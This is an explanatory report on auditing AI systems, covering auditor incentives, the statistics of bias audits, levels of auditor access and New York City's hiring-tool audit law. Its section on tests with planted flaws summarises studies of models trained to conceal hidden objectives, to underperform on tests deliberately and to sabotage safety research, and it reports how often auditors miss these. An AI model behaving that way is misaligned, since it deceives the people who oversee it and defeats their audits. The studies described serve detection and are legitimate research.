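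Penalties also fell in 2025. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In the incentive model, smaller penalties make a false pass more attractive. More lenient inspections would have the same effect, but they would also report fewer deficiencies, so the published deficiency rate could improve while audits got worse. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because the law keeps most of the inspection process confidential.

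The client pays the auditor in nearly every case behind these figures, so they can't show how much difference that makes. Credit ratings allow a comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which fits the model.

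### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing, toy and electronics brands commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The brand, the factory or the factory's agent may pay for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory so that differences between good and bad factories would not distort the result.

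Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Teams recorded 4 per cent fewer when one of their members had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams recorded more violations, and all-male teams recorded fewer than all-female or mixed ones. Training and team make-up, which the incentive model leaves out, had effects similar in size to that of payment.

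The study was not an experiment, but the brands usually decided who paid, and the researchers' interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. A more serious limitation is that nobody re-checked the factories, so the study cannot show why auditors recorded almost one fewer violation on the second visit than on the first, and fewer still on the third. The factories may have improved, or the auditors may have become less strict.

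The 8 per cent gap is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. The gap is the difference between two kinds of audit, so it doesn't count violations that both missed, and audits that the brand paid for may have missed many too. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan burned down a few weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Hundreds of workers died, some trapped by locked exits.

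Short and colleagues also cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell other services to the same client. If policies create a large market for AI audits, the extra firms would increase capacity but also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient auditor.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

An auditor can please a client without writing anything false. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook's assessor, PwC, found in its 2017 report that the company's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. By then, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on 87 million users, as the privacy group EPIC (2018) pointed out. PwC's assessment covered the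 period in which Cambridge Analytica gained access, according to The Star (2018).

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains how this could happen. Facebook, and Google under a similar order, chose an *attestation*, an audit in which managers describe the company's controls and the auditor looks for evidence that they exist. Google's assessors examined seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. A security expert whom Gray quotes compares this to a high jumper who designs the bar. Another explains that such an assessor checks whether a company has a strong password policy, while a real tester would try to set a weak password.

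PwC's conclusion may therefore have been accurate by the criteria Facebook had written. If so, $q$ in the model is close to zero because there is no false statement to catch. A second auditor using the same criteria would also pass the company, so re-checks help only if someone other than the client sets the criteria.

After the scandal, the FTC and Facebook agreed a $5 billion settlement, which a court approved in April 2020. According to JD Supra, the new order required assessors to gather their own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements, and gave the FTC a veto over the choice of assessor. Facebook, now called Meta, hired the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Swift (2021) revealed that in July 2021 Protiviti had reported significant "gaps and weaknesses" in the new privacy programme.

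The FTC relied on these findings in 2023 when it proposed tighter restrictions on Meta, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. Meta called the proposal baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy programme.

Meta paid for both the favourable and the critical assessment, so paying the auditor does not guarantee a favourable result. The stricter order is one likely reason for the change. But PwC had already criticised Facebook in 2019, under the old order, as The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports. By then the FTC was investigating, and another favourable report could have badly damaged PwC's reputation. Both explanations fit the model, and one company's history can't show which is correct.

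### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform worked in a field with an agreed measure. Everyone accepted that a boiler should emit no more than 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, and a second team could repeat the measurement cheaply within days. Many AI harms have no agreed measure. Two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a chatbot makes its users emotionally dependent, or whether an applicant received an adequate explanation. If a regulator paid auditors for matching a second team's findings in such cases, it would reward them for guessing that team's opinion.

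Re-checks can also take staff away from new evaluations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. By the time someone repeats an evaluation, the developer may also have changed the model.

Supporters of re-checks can reply that some AI measurements are as easy to repeat as a pollution reading. An analyst with the same applicant records and definitions as the auditor should get exactly the same selection rates, probably within a day. Error rates are harder to re-check because the analyst also needs to know the right answers. Someone testing face recognition can use photographs of known people, but nobody testing a hiring tool knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

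This reply is convincing for the arithmetic, but the result also depends on the records. In Gujarat the colleges took their own samples from the plants, while a bias auditor normally works with data the employer or developer supplies. If the employer has left out a group of rejected women, the re-checker will reproduce the wrong ratio. Taking the logs directly from the tool, for dates the employer did not choose, would be more reliable.

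A re-checker could also use new applicants, but then chance would affect the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and two honest auditors each examine a different set of 500 men and 500 women. Their impact ratios will differ by 0.1 or more about one time in five, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty. But if an auditor added 0.05 to every client's ratio, the average gap over 20 such re-checks would be almost three times what chance would typically produce. The pay formula in Gujarat also averaged each auditor's errors across nine pollutants.

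Honest audits may not reduce harm. In the Gujarat trial, pollution fell mainly at the plants with the most reason to fear the regulator. New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with an accurately measured ratio of 0.5 has less reason to act than a factory that might lose its electricity. The trial therefore suggests that new incentives could make bias auditors more truthful, but it is weaker evidence that they would make hiring fairer.

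### Changing the incentive

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the auditor's calculation.

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor | Evidence | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The client cannot replace a strict auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | Few auditors can examine the most advanced models |
| Payment from a common fund | The client cannot withhold or reduce the fee | Part of the Gujarat package | Somebody has to set the fee and collect the money |
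| Rotation | Limits future fees from one client | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | A new auditor must learn the system |
| Re-checks | Raise the chance of being caught | Part of the Gujarat package | Need an agreed measure and reliable records |
| Pay for accuracy | Makes careful work more profitable | Reported pollution jumped when bonuses began | Penalises honest disagreement |

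Random assignment would suit bias audits of hiring tools better than audits of frontier models, because many more firms can calculate selection rates than can audit a frontier model. For complex systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, so that they don't start from nothing each time. Even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip some of the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

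Rotating audit firms looks weak on its own, because a firm that must leave a client after three years can still use a reputation for leniency to attract the next one. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors, which would address the familiarity that may explain the 4 per cent difference but would not change the audit firm's financial interest.

Somebody other than the audited company could pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, industry-wide levies and business customers as possibilities, and find insurers promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, and a rejected applicant who never learns that the tool was unfair will not sue, so she costs the insurer nothing. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model because there is so little evidence about the alternatives.

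Audits paid for by customers resemble the factory audits that brands paid for. Like a brand, an employer that commissions an audit before buying a ranking tool wants to know about faults while it can still choose another tool. Once the employer uses the tool, it is being audited too, and a bad result could help an applicant sue it. Employers are therefore likely to support an audit before purchase more honestly than a yearly audit afterwards.

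A regulator can introduce re-checks even while clients still choose and pay their auditors. In the invented example, re-checking one audit in five was enough to make honesty the more profitable choice. The regulator could also publish each auditor's record, so that buyers could look for accurate auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old market, where most customers wanted a passing report at a low price.

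## What an auditor can detect

An honest auditor with nothing to gain from a false pass can still miss a fault. There may be too few cases to tell a real gap from chance, the auditor may see too little of the system, or the system may behave differently in use than it did in the test.

### Too few applicants

The ranking tool in the first section advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor divides it by its standard error, which measures how large a gap chance typically produces. The tool advanced 45 per cent of all applicants, so

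$$
z = \frac{0.5-0.4}{\sqrt{0.45\times 0.55\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.10}{0.070} \approx 1.4.
$$

A gap is statistically significant at the conventional 5 per cent level if $z$ is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only one time in 20. This gap falls short, but the tool may still be unfair, because the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for women to a 24-point lead for men.

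An auditor can work out beforehand how many applicants the test needs. If the tool's true selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, an audit of 100 men and 100 women will find a significant gap only about 30 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of finding it, the number of applicants in each group has to be

$$
n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times 0.45\times 0.55}+0.84\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.6}\right)^2}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 390,
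$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

An auditor needs far more applicants when the employer is selective. If a tool advances 5 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,700 applicants of each sex. Extra men can't make up for a shortage of women. In the first example, the auditor would still need about 190 women even with records for an unlimited number of men, and applicants who did not state their sex would not count towards the 190.

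Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. A tool that rejects half of all applicants would, by chance, reject all four members of a small ethnic group one time in 16. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a small group's rejection rate must be before it counts as evidence of bias. An auditor can use that figure to report that a group was too small to test, instead of reporting that the tool passed.

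In medicine, audits often have too few patients in some groups to detect a fairness gap reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, includes a simulation of how often an audit would detect a five-point fairness gap between two groups. The audit detected the gap 73 per cent of the time with 8,000 patients in each group, and 9 per cent of the time with 500. In the real data used to try out the method, the median group had 308 patients, and one group, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

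When a model's score is near the threshold, whether it passes or fails an audit can depend on trivial details. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models, changing only how the computer carried out the arithmetic. In one comparison, 6 of the 17 verdicts that sampling had left uncertain switched between pass and fail, while none of the other 43 did.

An auditor can get a larger sample by combining data from several months or years, but this mixes results from different versions of the tool. A yearly figure for the employer in the second section would have averaged the good months before July with the bad weeks after the developer's update.

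### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an auditor can submit CVs and see the scores. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, such as the numbers it learned in training, and can retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds *outside-the-box access*, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors interview staff.

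| Access | What an auditor of the ranking tool can do | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Submit pairs of CVs that differ in one detail and compare the scores | Faults that appear only with CVs nobody thought to submit |
| Internals | Search systematically for inputs that make the model fail; check whether it infers an applicant's sex | How the employer uses the scores; why the developer built the tool this way |
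| Records and staff | Trace a fault to the training data or to a decision; test what the developer did not | Faults that nobody recorded or noticed |

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. They argued that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, for instance to see whether a filter is hiding a fault in the model behind it. And a black-box test that finds a fault reveals little about its cause, so the developer may correct the examples in the report and leave the underlying problem in place.

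Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect any number of conversations in which the chatbot does not do this, but it might still do so in the next one. Showing that nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence that it does not tailor its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for examining a model's internals are still imperfect.

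*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it shows how the system behaves, works with any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets than other kinds of access. Both papers leave room for deeper access where the stakes justify it, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the tool's decisions and the applicants' sex and race, without seeing the model's internals, but usually needs more than this to find out why women score lower.

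Black-box tests can still reveal a good deal about individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that changes an applicant's sex, race and similar details to those of the favoured group, scores the applicant again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. In a trial on census data about income, reviewers who checked the 5 per cent of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55 per cent of the people whom the model had wrongly marked down. But the trial counted someone as wrongly marked down only if the same swap changed the outcome. If a tool penalises a hobby that is more common among women, the method misses this bias unless the auditor thinks to change the hobby too.

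### Secrecy and security

Developers object that auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets, or leak the model itself to people who would misuse it. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Leaks are a real risk, but other industries manage similar ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

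Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard against leaks. The developer can let auditors run their analyses remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers. If that is too restrictive, auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Contracts and professional rules can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues add that the most sensitive documents could go to only a few members of the audit team, or that an AI system could summarise them for the auditors.

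Remote access is difficult to arrange because some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. The developer will sometimes have good reason to refuse a request, but it will also be tempted to refuse requests that are merely awkward. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling such disputes. It would be most useful if someone other than the developer ran it.

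Access also depends on who the auditor is. A notified body can examine a model's parameters as a last resort, but Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that the EU's AI Act gives researchers and campaigners no comparable right to models or data. An employer that buys its ranking tool may also lack such a right, and if so, it can't pass one on to its auditor.

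### Tests with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many faults a real system contains, so only a test with planted flaws can show what share auditors miss.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted its automated grader would rate highest, even if they were worse for the user, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

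This supports the case for deeper access, but it is only one team's failure. That team may have been less skilled, and because it had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, the result can't show which mattered more. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a similar exercise with models that deliberately did badly on tests, had one team and ten models, too few to estimate a detection rate.

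In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit 16 times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. The agent had ten guesses per audit. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool.

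That tool generated many varied prompts and needed only black-box access. Tools for examining the models' internals did worse, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. But the agent, a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), often used its tools badly and followed false leads that some of them produced, so a better investigator might have got more out of them. Average success ranged from 51 per cent on the easiest models to 22 per cent on the hardest, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which of these models are most like those with real hidden faults. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the test gives no false-alarm rate and did not penalise an agent for suspecting everything.

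*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI auditor that looked for models someone had tampered with through further training. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the auditor caught 1.4 per cent of the tampered models when it could only query them, and 23 per cent when it could only read the training data. It caught 56 per cent with all its tools, but only 4 per cent without its tool for running code. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught about 60 per cent with or without that tool, so a detection rate quoted at a single false-alarm rate can be misleading.

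#### People with full access

The most discouraging results come from a test under conditions that favoured the auditors, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Then 25 people carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had the project's full records, help from AI systems and the means to rerun experiments, and they knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

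At one threshold of suspicion, the auditors flagged 51 per cent of the sabotaged projects and 31 per cent of the honest ones. At a lower threshold, they flagged 82 per cent of the sabotaged projects, but also 73 per cent of the honest ones. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17 per cent of the cases where they could have found one. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor found even part of the flaw.

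In the first section's example, 80 of 100 tools were sound. An auditor who flagged 51 per cent of the faulty tools and 31 per cent of the sound ones would pass 65 tools, of which 85 per cent would be sound, only slightly more than the original 80 per cent.

Ordinary audits should be easier than this test, because few employers sabotage their own tools and a flaw that nobody has tried to hide is easier to find. Many audits also last longer than 90 minutes. But the test shows that full access does not guarantee detection if the other side is skilled and dishonest.

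Several AI models also audited the same projects but could not run experiments. The weaker models did about as well as the people or worse, but the strongest probably did somewhat better. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws, though there were too few projects to be sure that it was better than the people. People and AI systems tended to find different flaws, so an audit that uses both can catch more than either alone.

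#### AI help and shared blind spots

AI can also help people search for faults. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to provoke harmful or faulty answers from a shopping assistant. On average, 4 per cent of their attempts succeeded without AI help and 14.2 per cent with it. However, participants often made little change to the AI's judgement of what counted as a fault or to its draft of their report. Because nobody had planted the faults, the study can't show what share of them participants found.

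An AI auditor may also share the blind spots of the system it checks, particularly if both run on the same model. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given fault 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the formula in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives

$$
0.2^2 + 0.5\times 0.2\times 0.8 = 0.12,
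$$

so three times as many faults escape both. More auditors of the same kind help little. At that correlation, any number of them is worth no more than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the true correlation for hiring tools, but an auditor can reduce the risk by using a different company's model or by having a person repeat the most important checks.

### Different behaviour in the test

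An auditor can also examine the wrong system. The organisation may, deliberately or by mistake, provide a version or settings that differ from those in daily use. Some AI models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

People can also behave better when they notice they are being tested. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent real employers four invented applications for each job and took several steps to avoid being noticed. It cites evidence that employers who detect such a test discriminate less than usual, so the test understates the problem. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because employers have a reason to look fairer than they are but no reason to look less fair.

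Data from live use reduce this problem. Logs taken straight from the tool show decisions that nobody can make fairer afterwards. They also include what a test leaves out, such as real applicants and recruiters in a hurry. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests, even though the developer's staff have the deepest technical access.

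Live data reveal harm only after it has happened. They also rarely include two applicants who differ in just one respect, which makes the cause of a gap harder to establish. The employer therefore needs to test the tool before switching it on, as well as check live data afterwards.

How often an auditor needs to check something depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring of a system's behaviour, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and occasional in-depth assessments of slower matters such as management and safety culture. Outcomes can change substantially even without a known update. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied five years of records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. In 2017 the agency's shortlisting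 rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. By 2022 the gap was 1.3 points. Both men and women were shortlisted less often by then, but the overall rate only halved, which is not enough to explain the change in the gap. An auditor who examined only one of those years would have learned little about the gap in the other.

### When each part looks fair

A hiring tool often combines several products. For example, one company's software turns CVs into structured records, another's model scores them, and the employer chooses the cut-off. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that a tool can discriminate even when each part seems fair.

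Suppose the CV software records part-time work as a gap in employment, and the scoring model marks down gaps. Together, the two products mark down part-time workers, most of whom are women. The CV software looks harmless on its own because it does not score anyone, and the scoring model, like the tool in the first section, can still pass a test with paired CVs.

Small gaps also multiply across stages. If women pass each of three successive stages at 90 per cent of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

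The impact ratio also depends on the cut-off score. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cut-off lets half the men pass, the impact ratio is 0.84. If it lets only 5 per cent of men pass, the ratio is 0.65. The developer's auditor could correctly calculate the ratio at the first cut-off and approve the tool, but an employer with a stricter cut-off would still have a problem.

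Sharma and Molamohammadi illustrate their argument with a fictional employer, but the Barcelona audit provides real evidence that a good overall figure can hide problems. It examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency shortlisted women at only 76 per cent of the men's rate for full-time jobs, and at 79 per cent for jobs with mid-range salaries. The records also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up nearly 16 per cent of the city's workforce, and an auditor who only compared applicants' outcomes would not detect that they were missing.

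These gaps do not prove discrimination, because the records did not include candidates' qualifications or experience. One person can also appear in many pairings, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that carries out such audits and would benefit if more organisations wanted them.

She also could not tell which part of the process caused the gaps. The platform's owner did not tell her or the agency how the platform matches candidates to jobs. The agency kept no record of the search terms its staff had used, and employers did not systematically report whom they hired. Even more complete records might not settle who should fix the problem. In Sharma and Molamohammadi's example, the supplier blames the employer's cut-off, the employer blames the supplier's model, and neither can fix the whole system alone.

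They recommend that auditors test the parts both separately and together, using the employer's own settings, and that the companies log every version and cut-off. They also want contracts to specify who must repair what, by when and at whose expense. They have not tried these measures. The employer with the ranking tool would start by calculating the impact ratio from application to job offer as well as at each stage, which requires no access to anyone's model.

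## Compulsory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has recently audited them for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI tools.

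### What an employer has to do

Suppose the employer with the ranking tool is hiring for an office in Manhattan. If the law covers the tool, the employer has four duties:

1. Before using the tool, it obtains a bias audit, and it renews the audit every year.
2. It posts a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website, with the date it started using the tool. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.
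3. At least ten business days before using the tool, it tells applicants who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.
4. It publishes what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long it keeps them.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require figures on age or disability. If the tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

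Few employers use the median as their cut-off. In the last section's example, the ratio dropped from 0.84 to 0.65 when the employer used a stricter cut-off, and an audit based on the median would not show the lower figure.

Auditors need no licence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. An auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. They also must not work for the employer or the developer during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest. A developer may commission one audit and share it with its customers, but each employer is still responsible for having a valid audit.

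The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, from one employer or pooled from several. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data, so the auditor makes these decisions.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's rules include a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 14 of the 23 impact ratios are below 0.8 and the lowest, for Asian women, is 0.33. According to DCWP's guidance, the law would not require the employer to do anything about these figures except publish them.

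The law is therefore meant to work mainly through publication. Applicants could avoid employers with poor results, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer tools. But an applicant who dislikes the figures has few options. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. But DCWP's rules specify that the employer does not have to provide a different process.

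An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost at most about $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so an employer with a bad audit result may decide to hide it and risk the penalty.

### How the employer's own description decides whether the law applies

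The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A 2022 draft also covered tools that led the employer to modify such a conclusion, but the final rules do not.

The test of weight can produce odd results. If a score and an interview each count for half of a decision, the score does not outweigh the interview, so the law does not apply. If a score counts for 20 per cent and eight other criteria count for 10 per cent each, the law applies, although the score matters much less.

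In the running example, recruiters read only the CVs at the top of the list. The employer relies on the ranking alone to reject everyone else, so the law covers the tool. Suppose the employer rewrites its procedure so that recruiters "consider" the score, work experience and education equally for every applicant. The employer no longer needs an audit if recruiters follow this procedure, but it still needs one if they keep spending 12 seconds on a CV and following the ranking. An outsider who read only the new procedure could not tell which they were doing.

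The same software can therefore need an audit at one company and not at another. Employers also do not need an audit when they use a tool to search a database for people who have not applied for a particular job. A scoring formula is exempt if people chose all its inputs and weights, because the rules cover only tools in which a computer set at least some of them.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a determined applicant could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the documents and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

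| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit and 3 per cent had posted a notice. Only 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

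The 5 per cent is a share of all 267 employers with jobs in the city, and nobody knows how many of them had to post an audit, so the compliance rate can't be worked out from the survey. Compliance would be 70 per cent if 20 of them used tools that the law covers, including the 14 with audits, but only 7 per cent if 200 did.

Some of the 14 may not have needed an audit either. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

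Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, because they cannot tell whether the law applies. The employer may use no tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have hidden its audit, or posted it where the students did not look. The term describes what the public can know, so an employer in null compliance may be obeying the law.

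Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but none had to give evidence.

Even published audits were hard to find. Students who could not find an audit or notice within 30 minutes had typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often beside privacy notices and diversity reports. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. None of the audits contained enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Applicants also could not compare the tool with human recruiters, because nobody has to publish the recruiters' ratios.

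### What the published audits contain

A year later, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation that had criticised the audits as too narrow. The team published its data and code. They found 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. These contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection, though null compliance makes this figure as hard to interpret as the 5 per cent.

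About three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, 16 per cent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the data source in the rest. Some test data could not have revealed bias. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

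Pooled records are real, but can hide what happens at a particular employer. Suppose the employer contributes 100 men and 100 women to a pool of 20,000 applicants, half of them women. It advances 50 of its men and 30 of its women, a ratio of 0.6. The other employers advance 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. The ratio for the whole pool is

$$
\frac{(4{,}455+30)/10{,}000}{(4{,}950+50)/10{,}000} \approx 0.90,
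$$

and the employer can lawfully post 0.90 on its website. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all used HireVue's tools and the same auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling could explain this without any breach of the rules, but an applicant would not know that the four companies' figures overlapped.

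Other gaps suggest that employers or auditors ignored the rules. The summary must include the date when the employer first used the tool, but this date was missing for 86 per cent of the audits. More than half the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if each group is compared with the most selected group, as the law requires. These auditors had compared groups with a different one. Some had combined results from several sets of applicants, and one appeared to have avoided using very small groups for comparison.

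The collected reports also provide little evidence on whether the tools improve. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but only 13 follow-ups from 2024. The other employers may have skipped the second audit or stopped using the tool. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the previous report. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, so anyone without a saved copy could no longer compare the two.

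Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One developer claimed that its audit ensured that "our candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". The public version apparently did not state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when the auditor lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Local Law 144 makes such audit washing easier because it requires a bias audit without specifying what a company may claim on the basis of one.

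### Why 96 per cent and 53 per cent can both be right

The two studies seem to disagree about how often tools fall short of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the impact ratios in the audits they reviewed were above 0.8, but they also count nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, which would put the share above it at nearly 98 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits.

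The 96 per cent is a share of ratios, while the 53 per cent is a share of audits. An audit contains many ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to put it among the 53 per cent. Another worked example in DCWP's rules has 2 ratios by sex, 7 by race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. Of these 23 ratios, 22 (96 per cent) are above 0.8, but the other is 0.789, so the audit would be among the 53 per cent.

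If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Real ratios are not independent, because the same applicants appear in several of them, but the calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. The samples also differ, since Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports from 2023 and Gerchick and colleagues had a much larger set that ran into late 2024.

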